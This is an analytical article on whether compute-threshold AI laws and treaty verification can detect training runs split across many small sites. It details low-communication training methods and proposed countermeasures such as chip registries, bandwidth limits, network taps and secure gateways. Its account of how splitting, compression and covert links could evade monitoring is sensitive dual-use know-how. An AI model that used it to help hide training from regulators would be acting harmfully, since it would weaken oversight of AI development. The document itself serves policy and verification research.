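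Rahman also found that a limit on speed does not restrict the size of the model very tightly. Each site normally has to hold a full copy of the model in its chips' memory to train alone between synchronisations, and some chips have much more memory than others of similar speed. Rahman therefore proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. MIRI announced in April 2026 that it had added this to the draft.

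Rahman estimates that the memory limit would reduce the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer would then have to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient, or divide each copy among several sites and accept the extra communication. For a model of the same quality, the developer would need about five times as many sites. The cost of a 10^25 model would rise by roughly 50%, from $31 million to about $46 million. (MIRI's April announcement had said that the cost would nearly double.)

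An extra cost of $15 million would deter few developers already prepared to break the law. The larger number of sites matters more, because each one needs premises, equipment and people, any of which could reveal the training run.

Rahman expects the burden on others to be low, since research workstations and standard servers with eight H100s stay below the memory limit. But the burden is growing as chips improve. Eight of the chips in NVIDIA's newer GB200 system already exceed both limits, according to the specifications Rahman lists. A university department with one modern eight-chip server might have to register it and move it to a monitored facility.

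### Registries, informants and inspections

Rahman rates each countermeasure separately for private groups and for states, and estimates its burden on people who are not training anything in secret.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Capping bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
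| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| 1,280 GB memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These are Rahman's assessments and do not come from the simulator.

A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap AI chips. It is well suited to catching this kind of evasion because training over slow connections wastes some computing power, so the developer needs more chips than it would in a single large cluster. Location checks would make it harder to file false reports. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. The authorities would also be alerted if large numbers of chips stopped replying.

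Today's chips lack this feature, and many cannot receive it through an update, so older chips would remain a gap in coverage for as long as they stay useful. Scher and colleagues think secure controls built into chips are probably two to five years away. Until then, governments would have to find existing chips through sales records, interviews and searches. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the 35,000 in the running example.

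The search could be slow even under the draft treaty's timetable. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by the tenth day and all those above 100 by the hundredth. They do not expect authorities to account for clusters between 16 and 100 until the second year, when one of the training runs Rahman modelled could be nearly finished. Sites below 16 would never have to register, although governments would be expected to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales.

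Whistleblower programmes tend to work better when more people are involved. A small team can run one large cluster at a single site, but a developer with hundreds or thousands of sites needs staff to buy, install and repair the equipment at all of them. Rahman would model such a programme on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects informants from retaliation and pays them 10–30% of any resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would apply the same idea to illegal chip exports, and Rahman wants an equivalent for secret training runs. MIRI's *Summary* of its papers for the 2026 ICML conference also recommends protecting informants who report forbidden AI research, because this requires no new technology.

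The argument is weaker for smaller runs. In the simulator, a run at the EU's threshold needs far fewer sites than one at California's, so fewer people could reveal it. A technician who installs a few servers may also not know what they are for.

MIRI's researchers differ somewhat on how well informants would work against governments. Rahman rates informant programmes "low" against states because one country's programme can't easily reach people working on another's secret project. Scher and colleagues consider informants very useful for international verification because they know things that foreign inspectors cannot otherwise discover. This is partly because the draft treaty offers much more than a national programme could. It would void secrecy agreements, provide anonymous channels and require member countries to offer informants and their families asylum or humanitarian protection.

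Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to sites where someone suspects a violation. Under the draft treaty, a country must grant access within 24 hours. Rahman values these visits because evidence at one site may lead inspectors to the other sites. Inspectors would need to coordinate their visits, since some training methods can continue after losing a few sites. Kryś and colleagues also count the difficulty of shutting down a scattered run among the main risks of distributed training.

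But the draft makes inspections hard to use in this way. It allows at most 20 a year in any one country, far too few to search thousands of sites. Each inspection also requires the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. MIRI's April announcement mentions random inspections, but the draft permits inspections only on credible information. Inspectors could therefore confirm a suspicion that came from an informant or a purchase record, but they could not find the network by themselves.

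Rahman would therefore add ordinary financial investigation. A private company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips leaves records of invoices, loans and deliveries, and auditors can look for purchases split up to avoid attention, as they do with bank transactions.

### How much the estimates can bear

The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. Rahman extrapolates from these by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. A later 72-billion-parameter run, Covenant-72B, performed somewhat better than the simulator's assumptions implied, but it used only 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10^26 operations very uncertain. The simulator's results also depend on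 the developer having enough fresh training data and on no site delaying the others.

How noticeable the spending would be depends on the threshold. Hardware for a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 would cost $1.6 million, which many companies could spend without anyone noticing. Hardware for a run at the EU's threshold would cost $31 million, less than half the estimated rental bill for the ten-job example. But spending $3.8 billion would be very conspicuous, and that figure does not include electricity, buildings or staff.

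The $3.8 billion run would also be poor value, because by Rahman's own adjustment for wasted computation, it would produce a model only as good as an efficient run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Sacks's figure for the leading models is about 10^27, which is hard to reconcile with Rahman's conclusion that such methods could match current frontier models. California's law mainly imposes transparency duties, and violations carry penalties of up to $1 million. No developer would spend billions to avoid that, but one might do so to get around an outright ban, which is the situation Rahman has in mind.

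### Renters and owners

Rahman disagrees with Seferis and Fist less than their papers' titles suggest, because they are trying to catch different kinds of developers. Seferis and Fist consider a developer that rents from large cloud companies, which have records of each customer and job. The developer in Rahman's paper owns its chips and has no cloud provider. Only internet providers handle its traffic, and they have millions of other customers and don't know what equipment is at either end.

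The "very low" rating is for monitoring by internet providers, so it does not show that a cloud company would fail to notice two of its own large clusters exchanging data. Seferis and Fist's method does not apply to someone who stays out of the cloud. Even if it did, Rahman's sites would be far too small to reach its rate threshold, which was about 900 H100-equivalents for a 10^26 run. At peak speed, a site with 16 H100-equivalents would take two years to reach the 10^24 operations at which the method starts to treat a job's compute as suspicious.

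Part of Rahman's argument also applies to the cloud, because low-communication training would leave providers less traffic to detect. But cloud companies would still have billing records and customer checks, so weak traffic evidence is a smaller problem for them than for a regulator searching a whole country.

Heim and Pilz, writing in Transformer, expected new fibre-optic cable to reveal a secret network. Rahman's sites use existing connections, so they don't need new cable. Heim and Pilz's point about money and chip purchases still holds, and Rahman relies on it too.

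### Whether compute thresholds can last

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, draws a broader conclusion in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He wrote it in autumn 2024, shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI bill than SB 53. Ball argues that if the threshold for customer checks is published, anyone who wants to avoid them can see exactly how small to make each part. He expected decentralized training to improve because almost everyone in AI had a reason to want it, including large companies short of electricity, universities with few chips and Chinese laboratories under export controls. The newsletter Import AI (2024) made a similar point that December, when Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1, noting that much of AI policy is based on the assumption that frontier computing will stay in a few large, central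 places.

Ball did not know whether developers could train one model across data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips, and he thought training would probably never spread to millions of home computers.

Ball's objection applies to Rahman's remedies as well as to the laws they are meant to protect. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes is another published threshold, and each lower threshold puts more ordinary owners under supervision. Ball fears that strict control would drive AI development underground, as prohibition did with drugs. Rahman would answer that each additional site makes evasion more expensive and more visible, if never impossible. That is a reasonable defence of a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but so much supervision is harder to justify for a transparency law.

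Ball also has an older objection, unrelated to splitting, that a fixed threshold gradually covers small companies as computing gets cheaper. If legislators raise the threshold to exempt them, it misses capable models that need less compute than before. He points out that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with eight billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. Later versions of SB 1047 added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have kept small companies exempt as prices fell. The bill still would not have covered those smaller models, even if the state had known about every training run.

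## The case for limiting or recording the connections themselves

Seferis and Fist would look for joint training in traffic records that cloud providers already keep, while Rahman would mostly ignore traffic and look for chips. Other researchers propose that a regulator make the links between groups of chips too slow for joint training, or attach devices that record what passes over them so that a monitor can check the developer's account of the work. These proposals come mainly from research on how rival governments could verify a treaty, so they account for an opponent with a state's resources. They also assume that the monitor knows where the data centre is and can get inside.

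### Chips that connect only to each other

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, introduced the "fixed set" in 2024 to prevent "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer" (quoted in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2024).

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two possible ways to limit the connections between chips. In the first, the manufacturer groups chips into a pod and authorises each chip to communicate at high speed only with the others in its pod. The pod's connection to everything else is very slow. If the chips detect an unauthorised change, such as an extra chip, they stop working. The second, looser version gives each chip a cryptographic identity and a cap on how many other chips it may connect to. Only a regulator can raise the cap. This version may be more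 practical, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and are hard to replace in a fixed set.

Both versions need new chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that such chips would take four years to become widespread after manufacturers developed them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts only modest benefits from fixed sets, because low-communication training has already reduced the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold. That is a good objection to a generous limit, but a regulator could set a limit thousands of times lower.

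### Setting a bandwidth limit

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapts the fixed set to chips already in use. It groups the chips into pods of 128, connected within each pod at the normal speed of around 400 gigabits per second. Networking equipment restricts traffic between pods to about one megabit per second, and a physical switch on it shows which speed is in force. Inspectors can check the switch in person or through security cameras, without access to the developer's code, data or model.

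Some new hardware already has a natural boundary for such a limit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on racks of 72 chips, where each chip has 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth inside the rack but only 0.05 terabytes per second (400 gigabits per second) to other racks.

A limit can separate training from inference because copies of a model that are only answering users have no need to communicate with one another. Each takes in text and sends out text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one full gradient is

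671 × 10^9 × 2 ≈ 1.3 × 10^12 bytes

or about 1.3 terabytes. In ordinary data-parallel training, each copy sends that much at every step and receives the same amount back. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is about 1.3 × 10^11 bytes per second in each direction. For inference, they assume a rack of 72 chips that each process up to 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

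Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much bandwidth as inference.

Scher and Thiergart had found an even larger gap for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. Each pod needed 131 gigabytes per second for training and 85 kilobytes per second for inference. They supposed that an evader would synchronise copies of the model only once every 100 steps and compress each update a hundredfold, which would reduce the traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 megabytes per second. They then chose a limit of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) per second, so that even this run would take about a hundred times longer.

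### A training run under the limit

Under a one-megabit limit, ordinary training of the 671-billion-parameter model would take four months to send a single gradient. With the 10,000-fold reduction, training would run at less than a hundredth of its normal speed, so a 100-day run would take about 29 years. To train at full speed, the developer would have to reduce the traffic by a factor of about a million.

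One megabit per second is also too slow for inference on recent hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that the rack in their example needs about eleven times that. They suggest a default limit of one to ten megabits per second, but even ten is slightly too low for this rack unless the operator compresses the text. At ten megabits, the same low-communication run would take about three years instead of 29. Seferis and Fist regard a delay of that length as "effectively safe", but another elevenfold reduction in training traffic would remove it entirely. Faster inference chips would require an even higher limit. Scher and Thiergart think that compression could shrink tokens to less than one bit each, which would let a regulator keep the limit low.

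A developer could also divide the model's layers between pods, which would exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a one-megabit link would carry only 12.5 tokens per second in this arrangement, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. The Llama run processed about 2.6 million per second.

The limit also causes practical problems for honest operators. Loading the Llama model into a pod at one megabit per second would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let operators switch to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. If data could leave the pods during these periods, copies training in secret could synchronise then. At ten seconds per step, each copy would train alone for about 17,000 steps between full-speed periods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model moves data in only one direction, so a regulator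 could keep the outgoing limit in place while the model loads. They also suggest loading models from a server that the monitor trusts.

Some operators split inference between sites, with one site reading the user's prompt and another writing the answer. The first site has to send the second a large cache of intermediate results. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) calculates that a link of 100 gigabits per second can support only about 1.16 requests per second for one 70-billion-parameter model. This implies nearly 11 gigabytes per request, which would take more than two hours to send at ten megabits per second. Operators under such a limit would have to keep both stages in one pod.

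### Which clusters could have a limit

Limiting connections suits chips that their owner has set aside for inference. Suppose the developer with ten rented clusters, from the earlier example, claims that they are all serving users. The provider could limit the connections out of every pod so that the ten jobs could no longer train one model at a useful speed. Nobody would have to judge whether the traffic between the clusters looked suspicious. If the developer refused the limit, the monitor could treat the clusters as possible training capacity and ask how they were being used.

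Most training clusters could not operate under such a limit. California's law does not ban training large models, and limiting every cluster would slow lawful training as much as concealed training. The limit makes more sense under a treaty that bans large runs, or as a voluntary way for a company to prove that certain chips are not training anything.

Even then, a developer could train a small model inside a single pod. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would take about six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about sixty to reach California's, but only seven or eight months to reach the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Smaller pods would close this loophole, but they would make inference on large models less efficient.

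Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with, because much of the computation is inference. The model attempts tasks on one group of chips, and a smaller group uses the results to update its parameters. The run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* used between 3.9 and 5.4 inference chips for every training chip. A limit would slow the delivery of updated parameters to the inference chips, but they could keep working through tasks. At ten megabits per second, each delivery would take 12 days for a 671-billion-parameter model. A developer might get around this by training only a small part of the model and sending just the parts that changed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a limit would prevent this kind of training.

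### Recording the traffic

A network tap copies data as it passes through a connection, so it reveals what the data contains, which a bandwidth limit does not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers two places for taps. The first is between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory. These connections carry terabytes per second and use proprietary parts, often packaged together with the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. The second is on the network cards and switches that connect servers and racks, which carry around 100 gigabytes per second and follow more open standards.

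Cankaya explains in *Research Note* that a tap captures traffic at its own level of the network and anything going higher, but not traffic that stays below. The outer taps therefore miss some of a cluster's work. This matters a lot to a monitor who wants to know everything the cluster does, but less to one looking for parallel splitting, because the parts run on different clusters and their updates have to cross the boundary.

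Even an outer tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it can keep only a sample. Baker and colleagues sketch a procedure:

1. The monitor and the developer both inspect the taps, then install them throughout the cluster in casings that show any tampering.
2. The taps record random samples of the data going into and out of the chips, including kernels, the small programs that the chips execute.
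3. On computers that both sides have secured, the monitor re-runs some of the kernels to confirm that the instructions do what the developer says they do.
4. The monitor compares the samples with the code the developer declared, and decides whether the cluster ran that code and nothing else.

Baker and colleagues call the last step an unsolved problem. A monitor could work out from the declared code what the traffic should contain, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic, but neither method is ready. Finding a split run may be easier, since the monitor only has to recognise that two clusters are exchanging model updates. Encryption could still prevent this unless the developer shares the keys.

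The samples contain trade secrets and users' data, so the analysis has to happen somewhere both sides trust. In one arrangement, the monitor supplies and operates the computers while the developer controls every connection out of the building and supervises the monitor's staff. For precise results, a treaty might also need one tap per chip, which would mean millions of devices. One tap per rack would be much cheaper but would leave more room for undeclared work.

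### A gateway for a whole data centre

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid much of this installation by monitoring the data centre's links to the outside world. They designed a "Secure Gateway Device" for data centres that mainly serve language models to customers. It works as follows:

1. All traffic into and out of the building passes through the gateway, preferably at a point where the data centre has already removed the encryption used on the internet.
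2. The gateway replaces the parts of each data packet's addressing information that could hide a message. The replacement values are random, and each side contributes to choosing them. It then releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.
3. The gateway computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The monitor receives only the hashes, and the developer has to keep the original data.
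4. Later, the monitor chooses some of the hashes. The developer must send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that it gives the same result.

Simple optical splitters give each side a copy of the light signals, so the developer can confirm that only hashes reach the monitor, and the monitor can confirm that nobody has altered them. The two sides therefore do not have to agree on a processor that both trust.

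Sampling keeps the checks affordable. If a fraction p of the records is false and the monitor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, a monitor has a 96% chance of catching a developer who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

If two data centres were training one model, the updates would pass through both gateways and leave hashes at each. The developer would have to declare the training or invent other work that produced exactly the same data. Two clusters behind the same gateway could still exchange updates unnoticed, so Cankaya and colleagues plan additional taps on the internal network.

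The largest remaining gap is in checking the work by re-running it. Language models do not always give identical results when a computation is repeated, so the facility must allow small differences, and a developer could hide information in them. For 200,000 chips serving users at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate the hidden capacity at about 40 megabits per second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. A site in the 10^25 run that Rahman modelled needed the same bandwidth. But chips fully occupied with serving users cannot also train, so a data centre doing both would have less capacity to hide data. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable would shrink the gap further, and developers have begun to release it.

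### Totals, rates and contents

| | Adding up traffic (Seferis and Fist) | Bandwidth limit | Network taps or gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor learns | Total data exchanged between jobs | Whether the rate stays below a limit | The contents of sampled traffic |
| Whom it must trust | Cloud providers | The developer, if the limit is only software; otherwise inspectors and equipment makers | Those who build the taps and run the secure facility |
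| What someone must install | Very little, but providers must share records | Switches at every pod, plus cameras | Taps on servers or racks, or gateways at the edge, plus storage and a secure facility |
| When it could be ready | Measurement now, sharing later | Software in weeks, physical limits in under two years | A demonstration in months, full checking unknown |

The bandwidth limit is the simplest of the three to explain and probably the closest to working against an uncooperative developer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who tested a software version on two machines, think a company could install one in a couple of person-weeks. But they call their version "trivially spoofable", because the developer controls the computers that report the measurements. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a physically verifiable limit would take less than two years to develop. Sarbakysh and Moskvin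 report that the engineering firm Amodo has since built prototypes of both a limiter and a tap.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using taps to tell training from inference and to confirm that a data centre runs only approved models, which a limit on the connections cannot do. It also proposes further defences, including wiping the chips' memory and accounting for all of a data centre's computing resources. No one has yet demonstrated the gateway, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a first version in a few months.

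### Links that nobody monitors

These measures work only if the monitored connections are the only ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that a hidden radio device as fast as a 5G phone could bring a pod back into a training run, and suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that a developer would need to compromise only a few devices, which could pass averaged gradients between clusters on behalf of all the others. Governments might accept the expense of guarding against this in a few hundred large data centres, but it would be hard to justify for every company that rents a rack of chips.

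A cluster that the developer never declares has no limit, tap or gateway. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden clusters as a separate task and suggest tracking chips from the factory onwards. Cankaya and colleagues leave this task out of their design. The small sites in Rahman's scenario would escape detection unless inspectors found them through a chip registry or an informant.

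## How much data must clusters exchange to train one model?

The exchange test proposed by Seferis and Fist works only if clusters that train one model together must exchange more than D. In ordinary training they exceed any plausible D many times over. Low-communication methods have greatly reduced this traffic since 2023, so the test now depends on how far developers can cut it with those methods before the model gets worse.

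### Traffic in ordinary training

Copies in an ordinary data-parallel run exchange a full gradient at every update. If the model has N parameters, each entry of the gradient takes b bytes and the run makes U updates, the volume is

V = b × N × U

When K clusters combine their gradients in a ring, each sends 2(1 − 1/K) times the size of one gradient and receives the same amount. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) uses the same factor as a lower bound on what the busiest participant must send and receive in any arrangement. For two clusters the factor is exactly 1, so each transfers one gradient's worth of data in each direction.

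According to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens with 16,000 H100s. Training a model of that size on that many tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. At two bytes per entry, one gradient is 0.81 terabytes. If two clusters shared the run and each sent the other a full gradient at every update, each would send 810,000 terabytes over a million updates.

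A million updates is probably too high an estimate for a frontier run. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek-V3 needed only about 235,000, because it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. With the same batch size, the Llama run would make 238,000 updates and each cluster would send 193,000 terabytes. Charles and colleagues assume 26 seconds per update when they simulate a model of this size, and at that speed a million updates would take ten months. A regulator who assumes a million updates will set D about four times too high for a developer who makes 238,000.

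The formula becomes more useful with training compute in it. The number of updates is the number of training tokens divided by G, the number of tokens in a batch, and N times the number of training tokens is C/6. So

V = b × C / (6 × G)

The size of the model has dropped out. With a given batch size, a small model trained on a lot of text generates as much traffic as a large model trained on less, provided that the two runs use the same compute. With batches of 63 million tokens, a run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations generates 529,000 terabytes, and one at the EU's threshold of 10^25 generates 53,000. (Models that send each token through only part of the network generate more, because the copies must still exchange updates for all the parameters.)

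In low-communication training, the copies synchronise only once every H steps and compress each update by a factor q. The volume is then

V = b × N × U / (H × q) = b × C / (6 × G × H × q)

Researchers often measure compression against 32-bit numbers when they publish values of q. The figures below all use 16-bit numbers as the baseline, so some are half of what the developers announced.

### Synchronising every few hundred steps

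Copies cannot save up their gradients and exchange them later, because each gradient applies only to the parameters the copy used to compute it. Most later work builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It uses two optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into changes to the parameters. One round works as follows.

1. All copies start from the same parameters, θ.
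2. Each copy trains alone for H inner steps on its own share of the data. The inner optimiser is AdamW, the usual choice for language models.
3. Each copy subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which gives Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The copies average these differences. The outer optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ, and every copy starts the next round from the result.

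The difference has one entry per parameter, as a gradient does, so each exchange is no smaller than before. The clusters send less data in total only because they exchange it less often.

The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each change forward into the next. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that plain averaging performed poorly. In their main experiment, they trained a model of 150 million parameters normally for 24,000 steps, then continued with eight copies for 128 rounds of 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better). Ordinary data-parallel training with the same data and compute reached 15.30. Using the same compute for eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

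Synchronising even less often made the model modestly worse. Perplexity was 2.9% higher with 1,000 inner steps between synchronisations than with 50. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the Llama model.

Exchanging 500 times less data is still not enough for a slow connection. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 over a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years with ordinary training and ten years with 500 inner steps. Developers who train over the internet therefore also compress the updates.

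### Compressing the updates

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 combined the two savings at a larger scale. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe training the ten-billion-parameter model in 42 days on up to 14 nodes. Each node ran 100 inner steps in the 38 minutes between synchronisations, then sent its update with 8 bits per entry. They argue that rounding an update is safer than rounding the parameters themselves, because an update contains only the changes since the last synchronisation. They also summed the updates at full precision.

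These settings cut traffic 200-fold. The run seems to have lasted about 93,000 steps, or around 930 synchronisations of ten gigabytes each. A node that took part throughout would have sent at most about 17 terabytes, compared with almost 3,500 terabytes in ordinary training. Synchronising took a median of 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States, so the chips were computing 96% of the time. When the nodes were spread around the world, it took 469 seconds and the chips were computing 83% of the time. Jaghouar and colleagues write that their software could run up to 500 inner steps between synchronisations, which would cut traffic 1,000-fold, but they chose 100 to be conservative.

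In Streaming DiLoCo, Google DeepMind's next version of DiLoCo, the copies of the model synchronise a few layers at a time, in turn, instead of all at once. The copies keep training while the data is in transit. They also compress the data further, to four bits per entry, with no measurable loss of quality (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*).

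Only the last of these reduces the total. As Charles and colleagues point out, sending the model in parts lowers the peak transfer rate but not the total, so it doesn't help a developer get below D. It does make a slow connection more practical. In a simulation of a model with 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo kept the chips busy 95% of the time with a link of one to five gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 300 gigabits per second.

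Douillard and colleagues also measured the total data exchanged in a real run, training a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with two copies and 100 inner steps. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, a 400-fold reduction. Both models ended with the same loss (a measure of error in predicting text).

The three changes may depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports using the second without the first on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The copies kept training for five steps while waiting for data, but still synchronised the whole model at once. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. A developer therefore can't assume that published techniques will work in every combination.

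The largest reduction so far in a sizeable run comes from Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the ordinary internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided most of each update into blocks of 4,096 entries and sent only the 64 largest entries in each block. Every entry took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so the cost per parameter was

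64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits

This is 73 times less than 16 bits, so an update took two gigabytes instead of 145. (Lidin and colleagues give the ratio as 146, which is correct for 32-bit numbers.) The copies also synchronised only once every 30 steps, which brought the total reduction to about 2,200-fold.

Douillard and colleagues had found that dropping entries from the updates hurt the model much more than rounding them. Lidin and colleagues avoided much of the damage by having each participant store what it had not sent and add most of it to the next update, so small changes could build up over several rounds until they were large enough to send.

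On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds synchronising. With these settings, the run would have needed around 5,500 rounds, so a participant who stayed for the whole run would have uploaded about 11 terabytes.

The same participant would have downloaded much more, roughly 170 terabytes, because each participant in Covenant-72B downloaded every other participant's updates. In a ring, each would have received less than two updates' worth of data per round. With this kind of compression, the formula for V gives how much each cluster uploads but not how much it downloads, which grows with the number of clusters.

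Covenant-72B did about as well as older models of similar size trained in single clusters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. LLaMA-2-70B trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but Covenant-72B may have had better data, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. In March 2026 they described the run as the largest of its kind.

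### Clusters that run at different speeds

In all these methods, the copies still have to finish their inner steps at about the same time. A developer who rents from several providers may get different chips from each, and a fault in one cluster would leave the others waiting.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this constraint. Each cluster trains continuously and exchanges parts of the model with a central server. The server waits until a minimum number of clusters have sent their updates, then allows a short grace period for others if there is time to spare. It combines the updates it has received, giving more weight to clusters that have processed more data, and sends out the result. A cluster that has failed can rejoin later and receive the changes it missed.

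The evidence for its reliability comes from simulated faults. In a system of 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average, a single large job would spend 40% of its time on useful work, even if it could continue with fewer chips after a fault. Eight separate clusters would spend 80%. Google also trained real models on far fewer chips, shrinking the batches to imitate the simulated faults, and found that they performed about as well as models trained the ordinary way.

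Decoupled DiLoCo does not reduce the volume of data any further, because each cluster still sends and receives every part of the model once per round. But it makes a split run easier to organise. Dean Ball's doubt about combining data centres with different owners is also less convincing now, because Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants over its run.

### What rare synchronisation costs

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them does not fully recover what each has learned. Charles and colleagues measured this effect by training models of many sizes with one, two, four or eight copies that synchronised every 30 steps. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary training on the same amount of data, with a positive number meaning a worse model.

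| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Small percentage differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the paper's fit for ordinary training, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of N, and a developer would need about 23% more compute to offset a 1% higher loss. By that conversion, training with eight copies wasted more than half the compute at 35 million parameters but only about a fifth at 2.4 billion.

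Epoch AI infers from the same experiments that going from one copy to eight is like dividing the available compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 copies would need six times the compute of a centralised run. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and Charles and colleagues tested only up to eight copies.

The wasted compute also makes it harder to stay under a threshold, because every extra operation counts towards the limit. By Epoch AI's rule, the thirteen-part split in the running example would need about 1.65 times as much compute to produce an equally good model, so each part would go over the EU's threshold. Adding parts reduces the compute in each one but wastes more overall, and the developer would need about 22 parts to keep each one under the threshold.

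The penalty may be smaller for very large models, but the one direct test above 2.4 billion parameters does not support assuming that it disappears at the frontier. Up to that size, the penalty shrinks steadily as models grow, whatever the number of copies. If the curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to these results continued, four copies would reach a lower loss than ordinary training at around four billion parameters, and eight copies at around ten billion. At ten billion parameters, however, the loss with four copies was still 0.3% higher than with ordinary training, no better than at 2.4 billion. The settings may partly explain this, because Charles and colleagues predicted them from smaller models and did not tune them for the two largest.

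Two other results help a developer who wants to synchronise rarely. Charles and colleagues tried up to 300 inner steps between synchronisations and found that loss rose with the number of steps, but less so for larger models. They also found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training does, which further reduces traffic because larger batches mean fewer updates.

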